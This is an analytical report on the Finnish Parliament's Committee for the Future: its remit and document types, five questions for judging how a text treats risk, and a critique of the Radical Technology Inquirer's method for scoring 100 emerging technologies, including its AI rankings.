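# Finland's Committee for the Future on artificial intelligence and radical technologies

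## What the committee does, and how to judge its treatment of risk

The Committee for the Future (in Finnish *tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of the Eduskunta, the Finnish Parliament. It deals with questions whose consequences lie decades ahead. Its duties include assessing how new technologies may affect society and drafting Parliament's reply when the government reports on the country's long-term prospects. Parliament has fifteen other specialised committees, many of them loosely paired with a ministry, while this committee's counterpart in the cabinet is the Prime Minister. The committee has published surveys of emerging technologies since 2013, and in the spring of 2026 it heard experts on the threats and opportunities of artificial intelligence.

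### Origin, remit and members

Parliament set up the committee in 1993, when Finland was in a deep recession. The initiative came from members of Parliament, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an overview by the European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. Government and Parliament had just adopted a procedure under which the government gives Parliament a Report on the Future, and Parliament needed a body to answer it. The committee was temporary at first. Some members, lawyers in particular, opposed it because they thought Parliament should confine itself to making laws. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000, after a plenary vote of 96 to 73.

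The lawyers were right that the committee is an odd body. A Finnish committee normally receives a bill from the plenary, hears experts and writes the report on which the plenary votes. The Committee for the Future "does not usually discuss legislative resolutions", according to a brochure, Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* (2018). Arter (2000), in *The model for parliaments in the future?*, concluded from a postal questionnaire and interviews with the seventeen regular members that the committee was not a routine part of law-making but helped to set the wider policy agenda.

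Eduskunta's *Valiokuntaopas 2023* (2023), the guide to committee work issued by the Speaker's Council, sets out the committee's present remit. The remit covers the Report on the Future, the factors and models of future development, sustainable development, futures research and its methods, and the assessment of technological development and its effects on society. Laws about technology mostly go to other committees. The Speaker's Council has assigned technology and technical safety to the Commerce Committee, the cyber security of public communications networks to the Transport and Communications Committee, and emergency-powers legislation to the Defence Committee. A bill on the safety of AI systems would therefore normally go to another committee, and the Committee for the Future would give an opinion if asked. This division of labour should last at least until the next parliamentary election,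 because officials plan a new edition of the guide for the start of the following term, according to Eduskunta's *Valiokuntaoppaan päivittäminen* (2026), a short planning note.

The committee has seventeen members, all sitting politicians, and nine deputy members. Parliament elects them for the electoral term in proportion to party strength, usually by prior agreement between the parties. Members from seven parties attended a meeting on 6 February 2026, which Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance chaired. The committee counsel, Olli Hietanen, and a permanent expert, Maria Höyssä, provide the committee's substantive support. In *Our foreign partners (6)*, an interview with Höyssä, the Dutch technology assessment institute Rathenau Instituut contrasts itself with the Finnish committee, which is part of Parliament and has no independent institute behind it.

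The committee's research budget is also small. Its 2019 slides list €12,000 for that year and €92,000 for each of the next three (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2019). But the committee says it hears up to hundreds of experts a year, and its permanent expert comes from the Finland Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku.

### Two main tasks

Technology assessment means studying what a technology may do to society early enough for legislators to act on the findings. The committee says this is a separate duty because technology so strongly affects the future and people's daily lives. Its main tool is the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), a method for choosing 100 emerging technologies and scoring their effects over twenty years.

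The committee's other task is to reply to the Report on the Future, which the government now delivers in two parts each electoral term. On its web page *Committee for the Future*, the Parliament of Finland treats this as the committee's main task and explains that its purpose is to let the government and Parliament take up a theme while the choices are still open. Since 2017 the committee has also handled the government's report on Agenda 2030, the United Nations programme for sustainable development.

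Even so, the committee spends most of its effort on projects that it chooses itself. But it has no right to bring a matter of its own before the plenary, as its secretariat explained to the Speaker's Council on 2 June 2026 in a memo, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (2026). Parliament gave that right to the Audit Committee when it created it in 2007, and to the Intelligence Oversight Committee in 2019. Nobody raised the question when Parliament made the Committee for the Future permanent. The plenary debates the committee's business six times in an electoral term, twice for each part of the Report on the Future and twice for the Agenda 2030 report. The secretariat asked for the same right of initiative as the other two committees.

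The secretariat is arguing for more powers, so it has an interest in making the present ones look weak, but the rules support its claim. A committee can ask a ministry for an account of a matter, and the Speaker's Council can put that account before the plenary. This is exceptional, however, and the debate ends without a decision. So the committee may publish an alarming study of a technology and the plenary may never discuss it, unless a government report provides the occasion.

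### The documents and their authority

The committee's papers have codes that are easy to mix up, and how much weight a statement deserves depends heavily on the kind of paper it appears in.

| Document | Who is behind the text | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Committee publication (TuVJ) | Usually commissioned authors | The authors' findings; binds nobody |
| Committee opinion (TuVL) | The committee | The committee's view, given to another committee that is handling the matter |
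| Committee report (TuVM) | The committee | The committee's proposal to the full Parliament |
| Resolution | Parliament, on the committee's proposal | A political demand on the government, without the force of law |
| Minutes (TuVP) | The committee's secretary | A record of attendance, agenda and proceedings |

Readers go wrong most often with publications. The technology surveys look official: they carry the committee's name and a parliamentary number. But they come from a series of commissioned projects that began in 2012, as the project page, EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, makes plain, and a commissioned survey is not the committee's position. Under the guide a committee may open a matter of its own simply to gather information, and such a matter does not usually end in an opinion or in any other statement of the committee's view. When a survey ranks a technology highly or passes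 over a danger, that is the doing of its authors. The committee answers for ordering the study and for what it did with the results. (The numbers can mislead as well. TuVJ 2/2025 is a survey whose authors finished work in 2026.)

A committee report is the committee's own text, but not every view in it is the committee's. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (2026), the committee's reply to the first part of the latest Report on the Future, draws on hearings with nearly sixty experts. One long part, as its heading states, consists of remarks the committee requested from them. It includes, for instance, the experts' complaint that the government had attached no probabilities to its scenarios. The members chose whom to invite and which remarks to keep, but relaying the complaint falls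 well short of endorsing it. Readers can tell the committee's views from the experts' by checking, sentence by sentence, whose view is given.

Parliament adopts only the position that the committee proposes at the end of its report, together with any resolutions. Parliament cannot vote on confidence in the government when it debates a Report on the Future, and the government has no legal duty to carry out a resolution. But the government must report to Parliament every year on the steps it has taken in response to Parliament's decisions, so resolutions are followed up in a way that recommendations in a commissioned study are not. Committee members who disagree with a report or an opinion can attach a dissent, so objections from inside the committee are usually visible.

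The committee's minutes can sometimes help a reader find out whether its members ever considered a study together. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 1/2026 vp* (2026) records eleven members at roll call and no quorum at the February meeting, when the Report on the Future was on the agenda. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 25/2019 vp* (2019) records thirteen members and a quorum at an open hearing on the committee's study projects.

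### Four terms for danger

An extreme risk is a possible national or global catastrophe, however unlikely. One example is an engineered virus causing a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity.

Irreversible harm is damage that later generations could not undo, such as the extinction of a species. It is not always extreme, since the loss of one obscure beetle species is permanent but not catastrophic. Countries have recovered from some extreme harms, such as catastrophic wars. The worst harms are both extreme and irreversible.

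A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change speeds up and may be irreversible. The Greenland ice sheet is the usual example. As it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past some point, the loss could continue even if the climate stopped warming.

A wild card is a surprising event or development that scenario writers use to test or change their scenarios. The committee's 2026 report lists the government's examples, which include the break-up of Russia, an ice age in Europe and the collapse of satellite infrastructure because of space debris. Extreme human longevity is also on the list, so a wild card need not be a danger. A scenario writer can also mention an event briefly, such as the end of the World Wide Web, without assessing it.

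### Five questions for a document

Counting how often the word "risk" occurs in a text reveals little about how seriously its authors took the matter. Five questions do better.

1. Do the authors name the danger? "Ethical challenges" could mean biased recruitment software or a weapon that picks its own targets, and a phrase that covers both names neither.
2. Do they describe how the danger would come about? A usable description has steps, and at each step a reader can ask who might have stopped it.
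3. Do they estimate likelihood or severity? A number is not necessary. "Improbable, but the whole country would be without power for weeks" is an estimate. A score for how important a technology will be is not.
4. Do they consider whether the harm could be undone? Governments mostly regulate by waiting for damage and then correcting the rules, and this works only where correction is still possible.
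5. Does an action follow, with a body responsible for it? "Finland must be prepared" is addressed to nobody. A demand that a particular ministry report back by a certain date can be checked.

Adding up the answers into a mark out of five would be a mistake. For an event that has never happened, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system, any probability is a judgement based on little data, and a clear account of how it could happen and what could not be repaired is more useful than a percentage. It can also make sense to act before the likelihood is settled. The question about action applies most strongly to committee reports and resolutions, because a commissioned study can only make recommendations.

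It is reasonable to question the committee about likelihood, reversibility and responsibility, because experts whom it heard on the Report on the Future raised similar points about the government's work. Besides the missing probabilities, they criticised the lack of a clear line between likely developments and improbable ones with very large effects. They found that the government had mentioned ecological tipping points without making their rapid, irreversible consequences a main driver of the scenarios, and that it had proposed measures without considering who should carry them out. Some of the experts leaned towards a different view, that foresight should widen the range of futures that politicians can imagine. They thought that civil servants had dwelt on preparedness and risk management and had left the opportunities vague.

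### What not to expect

Unlike a safety institute, the committee has no laboratory for testing AI models, and two people with a small research budget cannot produce their own risk estimates for a hundred technologies. Its members come from rival parties and have to agree on a text, which tends to weaken the wording. Part of their job is to find opportunities, so a hopeful passage about robots doesn't mean they neglected the risks. The lack of an AI bill from the committee doesn't mean that either, since other committees handle bills. It would also be unfair to fault the members for failing to foresee one particular event.

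Those allowances have limits. The committee picks its own subjects, hears whom it likes, has the Prime Minister as its counterpart and drafts the text that Parliament addresses to the government. Even with a small budget, it can record a danger that an expert has described and ask which ministry is responsible. An omission therefore matters more in some documents than in others. If a commissioned survey leaves out an extreme risk, that is weak evidence about how the committee treats risk. The evidence is much stronger if experts describe such a risk to the members in a hearing and the members then leave it out of their own conclusions.

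## How the Radical Technology Inquirer chooses and scores technologies

The RTI uses a large amount of science and business news to produce a ranked list of technologies. It began with a request from Ville Vähämäki, the member of Parliament who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies. In his preface to the first survey, published in English as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), he wrote that he had seen many lists of important technologies, but hardly anyone could explain why one entry ranked above another. He added that some lists served their authors' interests.

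Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi rebuilt the method for the 2018 survey. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) describe that version in the journal article *Radical Technology Inquirer* and claim to give enough detail for others to repeat it. All four authors are insiders. Linturi and Kuusi designed the scoring, Höyssä advises the committee, and Vähämäki was one of its deputy members. The committee paid for the method and commented on its basic choices, although the authors state that it did not influence the data or the analysis. Their account is a better guide to what they did than to how well it worked.

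The Radical Technology Inquirer is based on the observation that an invention often matures in one industry and then transforms another. The mobile phone industry gave lithium batteries a major boost before carmakers took them seriously, and grid storage came later still. Someone who studies only cars, or only electricity, will see such a change late. The method is therefore meant to cover every technology and every part of society at once, even though it can do so only coarsely.

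A reader who wanted to repeat the 2018 survey would do the following.

1. Collect news of technical breakthroughs, with the help of a large group of volunteers.
2. Sort the news into 100 technologies.
3. Divide society into 20 functions and describe, for each, the present way of organising it and a rival way.
4. Rate the maturity of each technology from 1 to 7.
5. Write a sentence on what each technology could do in each function, and score the effect from 0 to 20.
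6. Add up the 20 scores of each technology and multiply the sum by its maturity.
7. Show the results to outside experts and revise.

### Collecting the news

The raw material comes from a Finnish-language Facebook group. Members must open each discussion with a link to a source that reports a new breakthrough, or a big advance in an older technology, that could radically change at least one of the 20 functions. Other members then discuss it and add their own links. During the work on the 2018 survey, the group had up to 2,600 members, who started about 40 to 60 discussions a month. The survey used 1,600 of the links, which came from 213 people, 26 of them women. The links lead to about 400 outlets, nearly all in English.

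The Radical Technology Inquirer often cites popular science sites instead of the original papers because more people can read them. The team checked facts where it thought this necessary, and relied on business news for funding and practical benefits. Slides by Linturi from April 2018, on the Parliament of Finland's website, link to sources as varied as a drone-delivery company's home page, a YouTube video of a home robot, and a science-news report on turning carbon dioxide into formic acid. A company's home page is weak evidence of how well its product works.

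This procedure almost certainly favours fashionable technologies, though it is hard to tell how strongly. A technology gets in through a report of progress, and journalists cover a promising prototype more readily than the project's quiet end two years later. Military laboratories publish little. The same kind of news is also used to judge how mature a technology is and how much money is behind it, so the bias enters twice.

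They defend this by arguing that a small group has a limited view. Science has become so fragmented, they say, that nobody can find the unexpected alone, but important breakthroughs appear in the daily news and a crowd will recognise them. This is a good answer to the worry about missing breakthroughs, but it does less to prevent hype, because 2,600 people who read the same headlines can all be excited by the same company.

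Vasamo (2015), in *The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation*, raised several of these problems early. Facebook excludes experts who have no profile there and lets in uninformed opinions. People who post under their real names tend to contribute less varied material than anonymous users do, and using Finnish excludes most of the world's specialists. She also warned that an undirected search depends on the members' interests, and suggested an anonymous platform and paid scouts for particular fields. Because Vasamo had edited the English edition of the first survey with Kuusi and judged the method by quality criteria he had helped to write, her criticisms deserve more weight and her praise somewhat less.

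### Sorting the news into 100 technologies

The authors sorted the 1,600 links into ten broad groups that emerged from the material, then divided each group into what they call anticipated radical technologies (ARTs). An ART is a set of technical solutions that are expected to do the same job or remove the same obstacle. "Autonomous cars and trucks" is one ART, whatever sensors and software the makers use. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, but they are separate ARTs because different obstacles hold them back.

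An ART has to meet three requirements. It must show promise through a recent research breakthrough or clear signs that innovations are spreading on the market. Its function must be clear enough to understand, and it must have a chance of being mature and influential by 2037. Finally, the authors must be able to recognise its possible effects from reliable science news or workshops with stakeholders. They chose a 20-year horizon to give legislators time to change laws and make public investments. They chose 100 technologies because the number is easy to communicate, and they add that it left only an insignificant amount of news that fitted none of them.

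Because the survey bundles related technologies, its ranking doesn't depend on guessing which battery chemistry will win, only on somebody solving the problem of cheap storage. But drawing the boundaries is a judgement that affects the ranking, because a wide bundle can collect points from more parts of society than a narrow one. "Big data" was a single entry in 2013, but by 2018 it had been split into several, on the ground that the unrealised potential had moved from producing data to processing it. The survey openly states that definitions have to change as the problems do, but a technology can still fall down the list because its entry has been divided.

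The opposite problem is double counting. A driverless car is an ART, and so are several of its components, because they have other uses as well. In the 2018 top ten, autonomous cars, environment scanning and real-time 3D modelling each receive the maximum score for both passenger transport and logistics. All three rankings depend largely on the same expectation about driverless traffic, so all three would drop if it proved wrong.

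### Twenty functions of society, each with a rival

Each ART is then set against 20 functions of society. The authors call a function a global value-producing network (GVN), meaning everyone who takes part in meeting a particular need. Hospitals belong to several, since they provide housing, food, security and logistics as well as care. The 20 networks of 2018 are:

- passenger transport, logistics, manufacturing of goods, sustenance, energy supply, materials and the built environment;
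- exchange, remote impact (acting on things from a distance), automation of work, and work and income;
- health care, redressing disabilities, acquiring information, and proficiency and its proof (learning and showing that one has learned);
- producing experiences, safety and security, collaboration and trust, existential meaning, and power structures.

To draw up the list of networks, Linturi began with an intuitive set of needs and compared it with industrial classifications and "Yellow Pages" directories, asking what each kind of organisation is mainly for. He placed churches, for instance, under meaning in life. When a kind of organisation fitted no existing network, he added one, while trying to keep the number low, and he stopped when every kind had a place. The list was also checked against eight dimensions of well-being proposed by an international commission led by the economist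 Joseph Stiglitz.

Every network has two descriptions. The dominant regime is the way society meets the need today, and the challenger regime is a different way that new technologies might make possible. The authors took the idea from a theory of technological change by Frank Geels, in which a regime is the whole set of habits, skills, contracts and laws that keeps an established system stable. They expect the two regimes to exist side by side by 2037. Some of the pairs are these:

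| Network | Dominant regime | Challenger regime |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | Private cars with a driver, public transport | Autonomous transport as a service |
| Energy supply | Centralised and fossil sources, peaking plants | Renewable, decentralised sources and energy storage |
| Health care | The health care system, general health advice | Self-diagnosis, health games, individual nutrition |
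| Automation of work | Centralised automation, machines steered by people | Decentralised robotics based on AI and crowdsourcing |
| Safety and security | Material safety in society, social security | Decentralised, individual and crowdsourced security |
| Power structures | Regional and opaque power | Decisions organised by subject matter, independent of location |

Only technologies that help the challenger can get the top scores, so the scores depend heavily on which challenger the authors describe. For most networks, the workshops agreed on one. For sustenance, there were several credible candidates, including local food production with robot kitchens and fully robotised farming in the countryside. The authors chose local production because it contrasts more clearly with the present, which doesn't make it a more likely future. As a result, a technology that would mainly serve robotised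 farms scores lower.

The method is also somewhat circular. The authors sketched each challenger regime from the same news signals that they later scored, so a technology that inspired the sketch had a good chance of a high mark for contributing to the regime. And a network counts as well defined only if its challenger is likely to become more plausible over the next 20 years. The authors write that they were surprised and alarmed to find a plausible challenger in all 20 networks, but their definition partly guaranteed that result.

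The networks also limit the kinds of change the survey can register. The state of the environment is one of the eight dimensions of well-being, but none of the 20 networks has it as its goal. Environmental damage appears only as a constraint on other goals. The materials network, for example, is supposed to supply raw materials "with minimal negative impacts". The authors added an extra, empty network called Wasteland for needs that do not yet exist, such as settling on Mars or digitising human consciousness. They did not score it because they saw no evidence that such needs were driving technology.

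### The two scales and the formula

The first scale measures maturity and has seven levels. The authors developed it after finding that existing scales, including NASA's technology readiness scale, gave too little weight to research interest, markets and funding.

| Maturity | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | A reliable research team has published a theoretical model showing that the principle is possible |
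| 2 | Funded groups have confirmed the model in credible laboratory tests for the relevant use |
| 3 | A laboratory prototype works, but its cost or durability is still a problem |
| 4 | A working prototype meets the requirements for commercial use and beats earlier solutions on benefits or cost |
| 5 | Several well-funded firms are developing production models, or one such model is nearly finished and has investment behind it |
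| 6 | Customers are receiving growing numbers of products, and prices should fall considerably |
| 7 | Competing products are on sale, demand is rising, and industry, customers or investors finance the growth |

Each technology gets one maturity value for all its uses, which the Committee's report admits is crude. For example, augmented-reality glasses were close to maturity for maintenance work in 2018 but much further from it for entertainment. The report justifies the single value partly by the project's limited resources and partly by the argument that money spent on one use generally helps the others.

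To score effects on society, the raters first write a short statement for each pairing of a technology with a network. For speech recognition in logistics, the statement was that a delivery robot could converse with customers and act as a shop. Each of the 2,000 pairings, from 100 technologies and 20 networks, then gets one of six scores.

| Score | Criterion, once the technology has matured |
|---|---|
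| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect |
| 1 | Concrete benefits make it worthwhile to use the technology here |
| 3 | A tangible effect: €2–20 per person a year, or 1–10 hours of everyday life |
| 5 | A significant effect: €20–200 per person a year, or 10–100 hours |
| 10 | The technology is one possible way to bring about the challenger regime, and is worth over €200 per person a year or affects the weekly life of at least one person in ten |
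| 20 | The technology is a necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime, with the same minimum effect as for 10 |

The sums are averages for the developed world. Raters estimate the effect in both money and time and use the larger. Time counts because a technology can change daily life without much money changing hands, as robotic legs would for a person who now needs a walking frame on stairs.

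The total for a technology is then

**anticipated total value = maturity × (sum of its 20 impact scores)**

and the ranking follows from the totals. The highest possible value is 7 × 400, or 2,800.

### Neural networks in 2018

Neural networks and deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, ranked first in 2018. They scored 10 in passenger transport, meaning they were one possible way to bring about autonomous transport. Environment scanning scored 20 there because Linturi and Kuusi thought driverless vehicles could not do without it. In energy supply, neural networks scored 3, the mark for an effect worth a few euros or a few hours per person a year. They scored 20 in automation of work, which means the raters judged that decentralised AI-based robotics could not come about without them.

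The other networks were scored in the same way. Four contributed the full 20 points each: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. Seven contributed 10 each, another seven 5 each, and energy and materials 3 each, for a sum of 80 + 70 + 35 + 6 = 191. The maturity score was 5, meaning that well-funded firms were competing to develop production models, so the total was 5 × 191 = 955.

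Autonomous cars came second with 5 × 134 = 670. If the raters had given neural networks a maturity of 4, the technology would have scored 764 and still ranked first. At maturity 3, it would have scored 573 and ranked seventh.

Further down the ranking, multiplying by maturity changes the order considerably. An entry called "AI performing local work on global basis" had the second-highest sum in the top ten, 159 points, but its maturity of 4 gave it a total of 636 and fourth place. Environment scanning had a sum of only 93, but its maturity of 7 gave it a total of 651 and third place. The sums before multiplication are a better guide to which technologies might change society most, while the totals are closer to a measure of which technologies have both wide uses and momentum.

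### What changed after 2013

The first survey used the same basic idea with a more complicated calculation. It scored each technology on 25 indicators, 20 for its effects on the networks and five for its prospects. Linturi and colleagues added up each group separately, then multiplied the two totals.

| | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | On the market by 2020, wide effects by 2030 | Mature and influential by 2037 |
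| Volunteers | About 600 registered, about 100 active | Up to 2,600 members |
| Networks | Named after an expected change, such as "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic" | Named after a need, with two rival regimes |
| Maturity | 1–4 | 1–7 |
| Other factors in the multiplier | Scientific promise (0–2), global research and development (0–1), Finnish competence (0–1), Finnish access to markets (0–3) | None |
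| Ranking | Four classes of 25, with one to four stars | Points |
| Raters | Four | Two, with workshops |

The Finnish factors strongly affected a technology's score. If two technologies have equal effects on society, a maturity of 3, and one point each for scientific promise and research activity, the one without any Finnish advantage gets a multiplier of 5 and the one with the full four points gets 9. (According to Vasamo, maturity counted double, which would make the multipliers 8 and 12.) A ranking that includes these factors helps a country decide what to export, and the survey did address Finland's export industries. But it is a poor guide to how technology will affect Finnish society, because a foreign technology can transform the country whether or not Finnish firms sell it. Dropping these factors brought the ranking closer to the committee's duty of assessing effects on society.

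The change in the networks is the better-founded improvement. In 2013 each network's name already included the outcome, which left little room to ask whether the old way of doing things might survive or who would defend it. In a 2016 interim review, Linturi proposed using regimes. In the 2018 survey, he and Kuusi set out the interests of typical actors on both sides and the abilities and other conditions that each transformation would need.

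The 2018 method also dropped some rough outside measurements. In 2013, the marks for scientific promise came from maps of research fields by NISTEP, a Japanese science-policy institute, and the marks for research activity drew partly on recent patents. In 2018, funding and research interest became part of the maturity scale and were judged largely from news. Checking the list against publications or patents would be the obvious way to find out how far fashion had influenced it, and the 2013 method included the beginnings of such a check.

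### What adding up the scores hides

The Radical Technology Inquirer's sum is designed to favour technologies with many moderate uses over those with one great use. Its own example compares cloud computing with curing and preventing dementia. Cloud computing got 10 points from one network and between 1 and 5 points from 13 others. Its sum of 57, multiplied by its maturity of 7, gave a total of 399. The dementia treatment got 20 points in health care, 10 for existential meaning and small scores elsewhere. Its sum of 44, multiplied by its maturity of 3, gave a total of 132. The dementia treatment therefore ranks far below cloud computing, although more of the gap comes from maturity than from breadth.

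The Radical Technology Inquirer treats the sum as a sign of how much support a technology will attract, because research money follows the number of markets that might want a technology more than the size of any one of them. The ranking therefore predicts momentum but does not measure how much is at stake, and a legislator who reads it as a list of the most important technologies will be misled.

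The scoring handles rare and very large effects badly in three ways. The top class has no upper limit, so an effect of €201 per person scores the same as one of €20,000. Points also rise much more slowly than the sums they represent. Seven scores of 3 make 21 points, though the effects behind them could be worth as little as €14 a year in all, while a technology that is indispensable to one transformation gets 20, however far above €200 its value is. Finally, immaturity counts heavily against a technology. An invention that would completely remake society by being irreplaceable in all 20 networks, but that exists only as a published theory (maturity 1), would total 400, one point more than cloud computing.

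The developers of the Radical Technology Inquirer built its scoring with the Internet of 1993 in mind. They argue that nobody at the time could have called the Internet critical to any one function of society, but that it would have earned 1 to 5 points from most of them, and so a high overall score. The point about breadth is a good one, because expert panels have a real weakness for looking for a single great use. But the figures don't quite support the claim about the Internet's score. Even 5 points from every network would total only 100, which is then multiplied by maturity. The tenth-placed technology in 2018 scored 515, so the Internet would have needed a maturity above 5 to reach the top ten, and the developers describe its maturity in 1993 as low. Under the 2018 formula, it might well have landed in the middle of the list.

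The formula also doesn't include probability directly. It uses maturity instead, on the reasoning that each step makes full success more likely, but nobody has shown that a technology at level 6 is twice as likely to succeed as one at level 3. The authors compare the method to the forecasting that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting*, but the likeness is slight. Tetlock's forecasters estimate the percentage chance that an event will happen by a certain date, so anyone can check them afterwards, whereas a score of 10 for existential meaning has no date on which it can be checked.

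The survey also does not describe how events would unfold between 2018 and 2037. It lists this among its limitations, since it compares the start and end of the period and leaves out how one development might lock in another. This hardly matters for most of the 100 technologies. It matters for harm that is difficult to undo, because comparing two dates cannot show when people could still have turned back.

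### Benefit and harm in one number

A score records the size of an effect on a network's goal, whether the effect is good or bad. In the logistics scores, power lasers and ray guns receive one point because ray guns can efficiently disturb traffic. The authors remark that most people would regard some of these effects as negative, but they include those points in the total.

The scores for neural networks are easy to misread. Their score of 20 for power structures means that they are indispensable to a new way of organising power, whether citizens would gain or lose by it. For safety and security they scored only 5, while autonomous cars scored 20. These scores measure what a technology would contribute to a particular picture of decentralised, crowdsourced security. A reader who took them as a measure of danger, or even of protection, would conclude that cars needed attention and that AI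 could wait.

The scores also leave out indirect effects. Virtual-reality glasses may reduce the need to move goods, but this does not count under logistics because the glasses do not deliver anything themselves. Many harms are indirect, so the rule probably excludes more harm than benefit.

The 2018 survey lists possible benefits, threats and obstacles for each transformation, and in Linturi (2020), *Toward a better future!*, the committee had the transformations compared with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The authors argue that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, so no one can judge it apart from the regime around it, and that politicians should decide whether a transformation is desirable. This is reasonable, because a single score for good and evil would have hidden many value judgements.

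But the surveys present the technologies favourably. The first calls all its entries opportunities, and so does the Finnish title of the second. According to Parliament's page for the second survey's English edition, Linturi and Kuusi (2019), *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, one aim of the work was to find 100 legislative objectives that would ease the adoption of the technologies. A high rank therefore reads as a recommendation, even where the raters meant only that the effect would be large. Scoring benefits and harms separately would have required another 2,000 scores, which was perhaps too many, but the raters could have done it for the top ten.

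### Who gives the scores, and who checks them

In 2013 four people scored the effects, and Linturi and colleagues call the results "ad hoc judgments". Three were the authors, and the fourth was Hietanen, then the committee's permanent expert. Because a parliamentary official helped set the scores, the hired authors and the committee were less separate than the title page suggests.

In 2018 Linturi and Kuusi made a preliminary set of 2,000 scores, which volunteers and expert panels reviewed. Two of the 12 workshops covered the overall structure and ten covered the individual networks. Organisations in the Finnish innovation system chose the 88 participants, 42 women and 46 men, independently of Linturi and Kuusi. This partly follows Vasamo's advice to consult more experts. The workshops led to several improvements in the network definitions. Linturi and Kuusi then settled the final scores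 themselves.

Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues list this dependence on two people first among the method's limitations. The alternative would be a separate panel for each network, roughly as in the rival project TechCast. But a score of 5 has to mean the same thing in health care as in logistics, and no panel knows every sector well enough to ensure that without spending an unrealistic amount of time learning about other fields. Two generalists can at least apply one standard throughout, though a crude one.

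It is a fair defence of consistency, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The authors do not report how often the two raters agreed before discussing a score, or how many scores the workshops changed. They call their criteria "relatively loose". Choosing between 10 and 20 is especially difficult, because the raters have to decide whether a technology would be useful or irreplaceable in a system that does not yet exist.

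Small disagreements of this kind can change the ranking. Commercial platforms for the sharing economy came seventh in 2018 with 582 points, based partly on a rating of 20 for remote impact. If a second rater had given 10 instead, the total would have been 522 and the rank ninth. A change that small would not move neural networks from first place. The report describes the order as only indicative, which is the right way to read it below first place.

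Testing whether scorers agree would be inexpensive. Two people working independently could score the same 200 pairings from the same statements, and the share of matching scores would show how much of the ranking depends on the method and how much on Linturi and Kuusi. The European Commission's version also provides a natural experiment. The Commission began it in 2017, starting from the 2013 Finnish survey but changing the methods, and published a list of 100 breakthroughs in 2019. Kuusi, who contributed to both, made a preliminary comparison from the point of view of work, but the 2022 article leaves a fuller one for later.

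Linturi and his co-authors also considered using AI for some of the work. They rejected the idea in 2022 because they thought AI would be weak at understanding social needs and weaker still at imagining new ways to meet them. By 2026 Linturi had at least partly changed his mind, since he co-wrote *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), which presents its survey as the first AI-assisted inquiry of its kind.

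## What the surveys of 2013 to 2018 anticipated, and how it turned out

The committee commissioned two full surveys, in 2013 and 2018, and a smaller follow-up in 2016. Their publication numbers are easy to mix up. *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2013) presented the first survey in Finnish as publication 6/2013, but the book is labelled "TuVRad9/2013" in the follow-up, apparently because it came out in September. EPTA lists the English editions of the three works as 11/2014, 2/2016 and 10/2018, but the title pages of the first and last are dated 2015 and 2019.

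Kuusi and Vasamo, who edited the English translation of the first survey, added examples from 2014 and replaced the recommendations for Finnish policy with advice on how the European Union and companies could use the method. The forecasts quoted below come from the English edition, so some of them date from a year after the survey.

### The first survey and its winners

Vähämäki wanted a tool that could rank new technologies more or less automatically. The committee gave the work to Linturi, then at the company Sovelto, Kuusi, a futures consultant, and Toni Ahlqvist of VTT, the Finnish technical research centre. The ranking was to show where Finland needed more research, where it needed trials at home and where it needed help with selling. The committee planned to make its own recommendations in its reply to the Report on the Future that the government published in autumn 2013. It replied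 a year later.

| Rank | 2013, worldwide | 2013, for Finland | 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extremely dense processors | Open data and big data | Neural networks and deep learning (955) |
| 2 | Open data and big data | Remote work and organisations formed on the Internet | Autonomous cars and trucks (670) |
| 3 | Remote work and organisations formed on the Internet | Augmented-reality glasses | Environment scanning (651) |
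| 4 | Augmented-reality glasses | Gamification | AI performing local work on a global basis (636) |

The 2013 columns have no points because the tables in the English edition of Linturi and colleagues contain only ranks and stars, so a reader can't tell whether the first technology led narrowly or by a wide margin. The stars can also mislead, since they follow the Finnish order. Easy 3D imaging of parts came 18th in the world ranking and got three stars, while interfaces based on touch came 30th and got four. The bonus for Finnish skills and markets raised one kind of very fast wireless transmission from 49th place to 29th.

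The explanation for the worldwide winner contains an arithmetic slip. Linturi and colleagues expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to hold for at least another decade, and wrote that this meant about a hundredfold increase in density. Five doublings in a decade give a 32-fold increase, and a hundredfold increase takes more than 13 years.

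In his preface, Vähämäki called the research absolutely right for the moment but added that it would "most certainly be wrong in a half a year or one year". He wanted it updated continuously, perhaps through a website where citizens could propose technologies.

### The follow-up of 2016

In *Technological change 2013–2016*, Linturi (2016) had the narrower task of finding out what had happened to the 100 technologies since 2013 and suggesting improvements to the method. For the study, 132 volunteers supplied about a thousand links to technology news. The main results are two lists of the fastest-advancing technologies, one from the top 25 of 2013 and one from the other 75, with proposals for new fields to watch. The follow-up is mostly about speed, so a technology can be on its lists without being expected to have a large effect on society.

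Parliament, the civil service and research institutes were supposed to use the lists to prepare laws and research funding early. Linturi writes that many little-known topics from the first survey had since moved forward in government and that some had led to regulatory changes, but he gives no example at that point.

In the foreword, Vähämäki went further, describing the model as one of the best in the world, possibly the best. He wrote that it could predict the speed and probability of progress, and called this the key result of the follow-up. He also took the lack of objections to his earlier claim of uniqueness as a sign that the claim was essentially correct. This is a poor argument, because people rarely write in to dispute a foreword.

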